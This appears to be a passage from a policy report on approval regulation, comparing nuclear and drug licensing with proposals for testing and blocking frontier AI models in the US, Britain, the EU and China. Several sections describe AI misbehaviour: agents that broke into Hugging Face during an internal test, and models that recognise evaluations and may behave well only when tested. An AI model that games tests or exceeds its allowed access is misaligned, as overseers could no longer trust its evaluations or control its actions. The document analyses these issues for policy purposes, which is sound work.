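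In March 2026 NRC officials said they would have the rules ready by the 23 November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). They finished some of the rules. The expected dates below come from timelines by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports advanced reactors.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
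| --- | --- |
| Licensing framework for any type of reactor, which a 2019 law required | Final in March |
| Reuse of Energy Department and Pentagon tests | Final text released in October |
| Hearings for objectors | Final in November, with 18 months for complex cases and 12 for simpler ones |
| Smaller role for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Takes effect in February unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December |
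| Main overhaul of reactor licensing | Proposed in July, when the NRC expected to finish on 29 December |
| Environmental reviews and radiation protection | Expected in February 2027 |

Under the rule on the advisory committee, the committee would no longer review licence renewals, and would lose its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days (The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026)). The Commission could still ask the committee to look at a particular problem, but only one the Commission already knew about.

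It is too early to know what the final rules have achieved. The NRC's list of first-year results includes the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*, but the review for that permit began before the order.

### Test reactors authorised by the Energy Department

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14301, which told the Energy Department to approve at least three test reactors outside the national laboratories. The goal was for each to reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026. The Department chose 11 projects, whose developers paid their own costs and needed no NRC licence. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) lists five stages of authorisation. The developer signs a partnership agreement, agrees the approach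 to safety with the Department, submits preliminary and then final safety analyses, and passes a readiness review.

Four reactors reached criticality by the 4 July deadline. POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026) reports that Antares was first, on 4 June, followed by Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy and, on 4 July, Aalo Atomics. Three of the four were at Idaho National Laboratory, although the order had asked for sites outside the laboratories. Oklo's test reactor in Texas reached criticality in August.

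This was remarkably fast, but a chain reaction at almost no power produces little heat or radioactive material. It tests whether a company can build a reactor and predict how the fuel will behave, but not whether the cooling works in an accident, a question the Atomic Energy Commission worked on for years. The next tests will be harder. In late October the Department approved the programme's first safety analysis to cover full power, for a reactor made by Radiant.

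Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* defends the programme as a return to building and testing prototypes. It argues that when the first real test of a design is also the first commercial plant, every unsolved problem turns up when it is most expensive to fix. Douglas made a similar point in his Fermi 1 dissent, and a cheap prototype makes it easier for officials to say no later. The article concedes that the July date was chosen partly for publicity.

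The main objection to the programme is that it again has one agency both promoting and licensing nuclear power. After Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, the job of promoting nuclear power eventually passed to the Energy Department. The department now authorises private reactors under a deadline set by the president, and its secretary, Chris Wright, celebrated beating it. Officials who found a serious fault in June would have had to put the deadline at risk by reporting it.

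Defenders can fairly reply that the Department has authorised its own reactors for decades and that commercial plants still need an NRC licence, as Orrick's *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026) points out. NRC staff may also observe and comment on the Department's reviews.

How much the conflict matters depends on what the NRC does with the Department's findings. Trump's order called for the NRC to consider only new risks, not those the Department had already dealt with. The NRC's final rule is more cautious and requires an applicant to show how the earlier authorisation meets each NRC requirement, and to account for any changes to the design, the site or the safety assumptions. A weak design that the Department approved because of its bias could get a commercial licence only if the NRC's depleted staff failed to check those claims properly.

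### Deadlines, default approval and conditional licences

Deadlines are the simplest remedy for delay, but they do little about excessive caution, because an authority can meet a deadline by refusing. They work better when they allow for delays by the applicant. In 2026 the NRC put a uranium enrichment plant planned by Orano on a fast track, partly because it resembled an earlier design. Orano answered only about half of the agency's questions on time, and the two plants turned out to have less in common than expected. The NRC moved its target for finishing the review from April to June 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027* (2026). That is still faster than the 18 to 20 months such reviews used to take, and the NRC did not have to approve the design before understanding it.

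More reviewers would also cut delays without lowering the standard. The White House has instead proposed cutting nearly 200 full-time NRC staff in fiscal 2027, according to FedScoop.

Approval by default, which the November House bill on AI would adopt, puts much more pressure on officials. It makes sense when the average product is safe enough to approve without review. In the example, approving a product with a 1% risk brings an expected gain of 0.97. At a 2% risk, the expected harm is 4 and the expected benefit 2.94, so default approval does more harm than good. Applications still unfinished at the deadline are also likely to be the difficult ones, with a higher risk than average. A firm can also exploit the rule by sending a huge or confusing file to a small staff.

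The FDA still gives permission by default where less is at stake. A first human trial can start unless the agency objects, because the trial exposes only a few dozen closely watched volunteers.

Conditional licences address excessive caution more directly. The authority allows a product to be used on a small scale, monitors the results and then decides whether to allow wider use. Suppose p is 0.05, and H and B are still 200 and 3. Full approval would be a mistake because the expected harm is 10 and the expected benefit is 2.85. But if the authority first allows a tenth of normal use, and is certain to spot any harm before allowing more, the expected harm falls to 0.05 × 20 = 1. The licence is then worth granting, even though most of the benefit arrives later.

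The result depends largely on the authority's ability to notice harm and withdraw the product. If the authority fails half the time, the expected harm rises to 5.5 and refusal is better again. Withdrawal can be slow even after the evidence is available. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. In a trial reported in 2019, the drug did not work, but it stayed on sale until 2023 because the company contested the withdrawal. In December 2022 Congress made withdrawal quicker and let the FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

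## Who tests AI models and who can block them

A conditional licence depends on the ability to notice harm and to withdraw the product. For AI models, different offices of the US Commerce Department hold these two abilities. The department's testing centre, CAISI, can examine a model, while the officials who run export controls can stop one, as they did with Anthropic in June.

Other governments divide the work differently.

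| Body | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Who pays for the tests | Who is in charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISSI (United States) | The centre, if the developer agrees | Nobody at the centre | Taxpayers | An acting director |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | The institute, if the developer agrees | Nobody at the institute | Taxpayers | The science ministry |
| AI Office (EU) | The developer, and the Office if it chooses | The European Commission, mainly after release | The developer, and the EU for the Office's own tests | The Commission |
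| Cyberspace Administration (China) | The company, then officials | The same administration, before release | The company, and the state for officials' tests | The central government |
| New York's testing centre | University researchers | Nobody | The state and its partners | Binghamton University |

### CAISSI's money and independence

CAISSI stands for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

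The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Sexton puts it at $15 million. If five developers each released a model every three months, the centre would have to test 20 a year. A $15 million budget would allow $750,000 for each, with nothing left for developing better tests. Sexton and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, both want the centre to get at least $100 million a year.

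In April the centre's new director lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, an administration can reorganise the centre as it likes, and the current administration has renamed it twice.

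Some people think the centre's reported informal channel to the White House could bring it more prominence and money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice worries more about the officials now running AI policy. Trump has put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, and Toh thinks this treats safety as a national security matter that officials can settle in secret.

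The lack of public reports from CAISI does more harm than who it reports to. If CAISI's findings were public, like the letters of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, outsiders could see when the White House had ignored those findings.

The law also tells the Commerce Department to "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce. In 2025 the centre published an evaluation which found that AI agents built on the most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The finding may well be right, but a department that promotes American business has less reason to hold back bad news about a Chinese rival than about an American firm.

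### Stopping a release without a licence

On 12 June, ten days after the president issued an order disclaiming mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company cut off access to both. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*). Sexton notes that the department never explained the decision or said what had made the models safe.

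OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, having shared their names with the government. It said officials had asked for the limited release, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. Early in August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary testing framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it.

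*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing. No rule required OpenAI to wait for permission, so this is not strictly a licence. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor, which made a request from the same government hard to refuse. The arrangement also lacks an important part of approval regulation, because developers don't know which tests a model must pass. Merrell, the firm that wanted to sell thalidomide, at least knew which evidence Frances Kelsey found inadequate.

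The Center is a left-leaning think tank, and some of its worries are hypothetical, such as a president giving his own party early access to a model before an election. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a president may need temporary power to restrict a model. It wants Congress to require disclosure and court review when that power is used, and perhaps to give itself the right to overrule the president. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, takes no position on whether the June controls were wise. It objects that officials improvised with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

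### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, has tested models since 2023. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The British institute's budget is eight times CAISI's, but no law gives it a right to see a model. It therefore could not insist on access in September, when the two companies reportedly gave the American testers priority.

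The EU has solved the access problem without licensing models. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models themselves, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

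The AI Office can demand a developer's documents. If these don't show whether the developer has complied, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The developer must provide access. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

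So the EU can test a model and then withdraw it, but nobody has to approve the model first. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that the Commission has said it will focus on whether developers follow a voluntary code of practice, and has promised "increased trust" to those who sign. The Office organised the drafting of that code, so it has a mild form of the self-review problem. If a developer follows the code and its model still does harm, the Office will have to find fault with a code it helped produce.

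### China

China comes closest to having one authority both test and license. Since August 2023, any company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to assess its security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration. This is formally a filing, but in practice the service cannot launch until officials accept it.

The company does most of the testing. Under a 2024 technical standard, it must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from inciting subversion to infringing privacy, then sample at least 1,000 of them and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. A service can therefore pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for rude or biased replies, but it would not protect against a model that helped one user in a thousand to make a weapon.

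The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China were also testing models themselves, by putting batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba and reviewing their training data. Many of the questions concerned political content. An employee of one company said its model had failed at first for unclear reasons and had taken months to pass. China's rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so officials may never test a dangerous model that stays inside the company.

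### New York and California

New York recently launched an AI testing programme that Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* describes as the first run by a US state. A centre at Binghamton University will lead more than 80 scientists, who will use computers from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private bodies. The centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it will not see a model before release. From January, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. This will give the centre more to study, but not the models themselves.

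California's SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been optional, but a certified developer would have had a defence if someone harmed by its model sued. Under an optional scheme, the developers with the riskiest models might choose not to be certified.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state AI bills by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding bills had failed, while more modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. California's governor vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later.

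### Who would test and who would block

Congress has not yet passed a federal AI safety law. The table compares six proposals, including one from a company. The last column shows what would happen if nobody made a decision.

| Proposal | Who examines the model or developer | Who can block a release | If nobody decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Private verifiers that the Commerce Department licenses | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | The model can go on sale |
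| Anthropic's October draft | Private evaluators that register with the department | A federal judge, at the department's request | The model can go on sale |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA, in effect, through its recommendations | The model can go on sale after 30 or 60 days |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Outside evaluators | The government, in an emergency | The sponsors have not published bill text |
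| Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 | The Energy Department | The same department | The model stays off the market |
| Jayapal's charter framework | A new federal authority, in government facilities | The federal government | A high-risk system stays off the market |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and Jayapal's framework come closest to the FDA's veto, and both put testing and approval in government hands. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced their bill in the Senate in September 2025. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would bar a model from sale until the model met its safety criteria. The Energy Department, which would do the testing, builds AI for its own laboratories, so it would have an interest in the technology it tested. Jayapal's framework would also make companies renew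 their charters every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast.

House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy have proposed the SAFE AI Act. Their outline includes civil penalties, compulsory incident reports and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act would reportedly also place government evaluators inside the companies. Senator Mark Warner uses the same name for a separate plan, under which NIST would lead the testing (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The MONITOR Act reportedly combines licences with private verifiers.

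### Private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed plan for independent verification organisations. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. Those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion of spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* counts roughly five companies in this second group.

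The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the government license the verifiers of AI models, not the models themselves. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain how it planned to assess developers. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had failed to act. This rule would give verifiers a reason to write down their doubts that the Boeing delegates who knew about the ten-second simulator test did not have.

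The plan has two problems. First, developers would hire the verifiers, so each verifier would depend on a handful of customers, much as an AI authority funded by fees would. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the industry, but the industry would be their only source of this work. Second, the new under secretary of commerce would license and oversee the verifiers, write the rules and receive incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). To revoke a licence, that official might have to admit that their own office had approved a poor method.

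The bill would make a developer reduce the risk of catastrophe until the model's expected benefits outweigh it, which is close to the test p × H < (1 − p) × B. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion of damage and otherwise brings $5 billion of benefits. The expected harm is $1 billion and the expected benefit is $4.5 billion, so the model passes. It would fail if a verifier put the chance at 40%, and nobody has a good way to measure that probability.

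Testers can learn a lot by attacking a model, but they can't yet say when they have done enough to call it safe, so their methods will have to improve fast. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, uses this as an argument for private verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), responding to a similar plan, argues that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, because there are only about five leading developers. The Institute has the better argument about independence, but its argument about speed depends on money that CAISSI doesn't have.

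Trahan, a Democrat who wrote the bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, is now revising it. The July version would stop states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The revision she summarised on 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, but no bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Politico reported that the new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes (Lau and colleagues).

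### Secretary, judge or spy agency

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's draft has a similar 72-hour rule and similar thresholds for deaths and damage, but leaves the order to a judge and bars every other department and official from suspending a model. If the draft had been law in June, the department would have needed a judge to suspend Fable 5, and a way around the model's safeguards might not have persuaded one.

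A judge would give the developer a hearing and publish a ruling, neither of which happened in June. But finding a dangerous ability in a test rarely proves that a disaster is imminent, and the developer's lawyers would argue this. Baker Botts notes that no AI incident disclosed so far has come near the thresholds. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act (CNA). A company that could face such an order also has an interest in making it hard to get.

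Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation on 30 November. He proposed independent tests with government authority to block unsafe models, and outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to the companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

The American AI Security Act would give testers the most power. The Commerce Department would write the rules with the Defense Department and the NSA. Developers would have to give the NSA the model, information about its training, their own safety tests and their release plans, and submit all of this again after a substantial change (MeriTalk). The NSA has the security clearances that private verifiers lack, but it also breaks into foreign computer systems. It might want to use a model that is good at finding software flaws, and would have a reason to keep what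 it learned secret.

The other weakness is the deadline. The plan that the Institute for Security and Technology analysed also had one. CAISSI had to test every model but could not block any, and it lost its chance to test a model if it ran late. The Institute concluded that such a requirement is binding only to the extent that the testers can keep up. The NSA could at least insist on changes to the models it finished reviewing.

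### Models that stay inside the company

In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test that used an unreleased model. A check before release would not have prevented this. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, a research institute that opposes building superhuman AI, criticises the Senate bill because companies would not have to disclose models before training them or using them internally.

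Some proposals would restrict more than release. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order could also halt development and internal use. Amodei would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before the company uses that model to develop a more powerful one.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a system after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might not have applied to the breach that prompted it.

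Another House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks that involve AI. The board would have no power to regulate, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. It resembles the National Transportation Safety Board, except that it would belong to the cybersecurity agency CISA. If CISA's own advice had contributed to an attack, the board would have to investigate its parent agency, a problem the transport board also had originally.

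### The votes

From January, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a Senate bill normally needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and that overriding a president's veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. If every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

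Wiblin expects Trump's opposition to binding rules to make a strong testing law hard to pass. He sees signs of enough support in both parties for incident reports, whistleblower protection and kill switches, and notes that Congress can attach measures to must-pass bills. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass his proposed shutdown power before then. Congress could therefore give an official the power to stop a model before it agrees on who should test models.

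## How well the precedents fit AI models

Supporters of a veto over AI models usually point to the FDA or the FAA, and opponents reply that a model is nothing like a pill or an airliner. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, Hatz (2025) discusses similar objections. Critics of the nuclear comparison say that AI has countless uses, that its development is hard to detect and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz answers that a comparison can help even when a policy won't transfer, because it is useful to know why. A difference matters most when the older system depended on something that AI lacks.

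### Carpenter and Ezell's objections

Carpenter and Ezell think the FDA's method would fit frontier AI badly if legislators simply copied it. They had no obvious incentive to reach that conclusion, since Open Philanthropy, which funded their paper, has also paid for a lot of research on catastrophic AI risk.

One problem is defining the product. Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, but a model's users can train it further or connect it to other software, which may give it abilities the original tests didn't cover. Regulators would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Companies that build products on someone else's model often know too little about it to test it well.

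A licence could cover a model together with its safeguards and permitted uses, just as the FDA approves a drug at a certain dose for a certain disease. The Commerce Department has already treated a model this way. Londoño (2026) notes in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* that Anthropic's Fable 5 returned in July with new safeguards that hand more requests to weaker models. Anthropic's own plan for testing would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research (Quartz, 2026). These thresholds are easy to check, but they would miss a smaller model that someone later made dangerous.

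Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that anyone can list all the harms AI might do, let alone give each one a probability. They cite the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Reactor licensing partly addresses this problem by setting limits that engineers can check, such as the 2,200°F cap on fuel temperature. An AI authority could likewise refuse a model that can carry out a realistic attack on a power grid, without estimating how often anyone would try. But an authority can't set a limit for a harm that nobody has thought of. American officials had been licensing reactors for about ten years before their advisers pressed them about the danger of a melted core.

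Another objection is that AI risks can spread. A drug that fails its review stays off the market, but a thief can copy a model's weights (the numbers that training sets inside it) and run them anywhere. Developers can also publish the weights for anyone to download, and then nobody can withdraw the model. Conditional licences would therefore work only for models that stay on the developer's computers. The difficulty of withdrawing a model makes a check before release more valuable, but one country's licence can't stop a model trained in another. For this reason, Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules matter more for AI than for drugs. The history of drug regulation is mildly encouraging, because European regulators used to demand less evidence than the FDA and then moved towards its standard.

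Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation for AI, but it would need identifiable developers, trustworthy tests and a way to detect unlicensed work. The first and last are easier because few firms can afford the training and the owners of large data centres can notice a big training run. Trustworthy tests are further off. In the meantime, governments could learn from lighter rules such as registration and incident reports. American drug law developed in a similar way. From 1906 officials could act against a bad drug only once it was on sale, and they gained the power to block drugs before sale decades later. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a weakness in this approach, since the worst AI accidents might be hard to recover from.

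### Tests that a model can recognise

Some of the tests that AI bills rely on do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI's June proposal would have the government's testers develop such methods with the companies they test.

Better methods might still fail if a model behaves well only when it knows that someone is testing it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, says recent models detect tests and adjust their behaviour, but gives no rate. In 2025, Joe Needham and four colleagues measured detection by showing models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared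 with 50% for guessing and 92% for people. This shows that the model could recognise tests when asked, but not that it behaved differently as a result.

Even a small change in behaviour during tests could make a model look much safer than it is. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those. In 1,000 tests, officials would see an average of 0.1 dangerous acts instead of 10, and about 90% of the time they would see none.

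Car regulators have already dealt with products that behave differently when tested. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls during it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which tests some cars itself and certifies all new models, did not notice. Researchers at West Virginia University reported the excess pollution in 2014 after driving the cars on ordinary roads. The EPA later said emissions were up to 40 times the legal limit, and told carmakers that it would add tests they could not predict.

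AI testers could similarly study how a model behaves in ordinary use, or look inside it for signs that it has recognised a test. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, so prosecutors had someone to charge. A model might learn to behave well in tests without anyone at the company intending it, so the threat of punishment would be less of a deterrent and there might be no whistleblower.

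### Changes after release and danger before it

Developers often update a model after release, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same. The FDA already licenses some products that change. Rost counts more than 1,250 medical devices with AI that the FDA had authorised by early 2025, and describes a scheme for devices that change after approval. The manufacturer submits a plan setting out the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

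The scheme suits devices with one job, such as reading X-rays. Rost notes that the FDA had authorised no devices that used generative AI. The developer of a general model could not list every ability that an update might add. If officials reviewed only what had changed, they could miss how the changes worked together, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

Danger can also arise before release, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The older systems fit this case better than critics suggest, because the FDA can stop a first human trial and a reactor needs a permit before construction starts. Amodei's November proposals would extend government control to a company's internal work. The Patriot Post, a conservative outlet, objects in *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) that officials could stop a company merely because it had not met a standard, without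 showing that the danger was imminent. Regulators can already do this with reactors, because the applicant has to show that the design is safe. But it is much easier to train a model unnoticed than to build a reactor unnoticed.

### Few firms and few outside experts

About five companies build the most capable models and employ most of the people who understand them. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer who stresses that he isn't speaking for OpenAI, says nobody he knows in the Trump administration has experience with frontier AI. The Patriot Post says the government has studied plane crashes and drug side effects for decades, and asks why it would judge AI better than the people who build it. It quotes Amodei's admission that "we still only understand a tiny fraction" of what goes on inside these models.

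That admission also counts against leaving the decision to the companies. They know more than officials do, but they also have more to gain from a release. The government can hire experts too. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. The Institute for Security and Technology says the government could acquire the talent, methods and access to test models on its own, though it has none of these in usable form yet.

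Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may work only when there are few enough firms for officials to keep track of, and AI meets that condition more easily than medicine. However, an authority paid by only a few firms depends more on each of them.

### Licensing and free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means stopping speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that making developers get approval for tools that generate speech sounds like an unconstitutional prior restraint. Londoño worries that officials would use the power against companies whose models say things they dislike.

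Mark and Scher expect approval regulation to survive a First Amendment challenge. They think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people use the model to write, but not its weights. Even if it does protect the weights, they expect courts to allow a licensing system with enough legal safeguards for developers. Scher works at MIRI, which wants to prevent superhuman AI, so one would expect him to take this position.

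The main precedent is inconclusive. In the 1990s, US arms export rules required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court held that software could be speech. In 1999 an appeals panel also sided with him, but only over source code, the version that people write and read. The panel left open whether object code, the version that machines run, is protected. Mark and Scher say the panel denied it protection, which would support their view of weights. The court then withdrew the ruling to hear the case again, and the government relaxed its rules.

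If courts treated weights as speech, they would probably apply *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, go to court to justify a ban and get a prompt ruling. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaves the order to a judge, would meet this test more easily than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, with its outright veto. Mark and Scher think the larger obstacle is administrative. Congress would have to give an agency this power by law, and the agency might write its rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

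### An FAA for AI?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei calls for AI regulation modelled on agencies such as the FAA, the US aviation regulator. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough about the risks to target them well, so Anthropic supported only disclosure rules. Under his current proposal, an outside body would test the most capable models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those risks, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic (2026) published a similar framework.

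Amodei would let either a government agency "similar to the FAA" or authorised private bodies test models. The comparison supports giving an authority the power to block models, but it is misleading on testing, because the FAA leaves most testing to manufacturers. The FAA also has clear standards, such as getting everyone out of an aircraft in 90 seconds, and AI has few equivalents. Amodei warns against fixing standards too early, because under a rigid list, requirements that hardly matter could take up 95% of a company's compliance effort while larger risks go unlisted.

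Anthropic has a lot of money at stake. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece calling for licensing before Anthropic sells shares to the public, cites reports that the company hopes to raise more than $100 billion. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to protect its dominance. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported this month that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

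Critics are partly right that such rules protect incumbents. Anthropic's thresholds would spare small firms, but a start-up that grew past them would suddenly face costs that its largest rivals could easily afford. The Institute for Security and Technology calls the similar requirements in OpenAI's plan a "tollbooth". But large companies can also gain from weak rules. The AI Now Institute records that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked senators in 2023 for an agency that would license powerful AI. OpenAI's 2026 plan would require government testing but would not let the testers block a release.

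Others reject an FDA for AI altogether. Out of Control, whose writers apparently include Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, both from free-market think tanks, contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model often lasts. But research and trials take up most of those years, and the FDA's own review usually takes about one. Even so, a 60-day review would take up 13% to 20% of such a model's life, which is a real drawback if the model is safe and useful.

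The White House has also rejected the idea, at least officially. Kevin Hassett, its chief economic adviser, suggested releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", like drugs, but Trump's chief of staff soon played this down. In July an outgoing adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Without a licence, the administration can still intervene informally. Even Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks this informal vetting may be worse than an FDA for AI, because Congress would at least require such an agency to publish its reasons and allow appeals.

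The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, sees some promise in approval before release because companies would have to vet their systems first. It worries that officials would treat reviews as a formality and come to serve the industry's interests.

### Which differences matter for combining testing with licensing

Some of these differences strengthen the case against one authority both testing and licensing AI models, and some weaken it. Others affect only the question of whether to license them at all.

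| Difference | Effect on the case against combining | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immature tests and harms of unknown probability | Strengthens it | Officials under pressure have more room to interpret a doubtful result |
| Models that recognise tests | Strengthens it | Admitting the problem would cast doubt on licences the authority had already granted |
| Frequent updates | Strengthens it | The authority must keep re-examining its own approvals |
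| Few firms | Strengthens it | Each firm matters more to the authority |
| Few outside experts | Weakens it | Two bodies would compete for the same people, and one might lack the knowledge to question the other |
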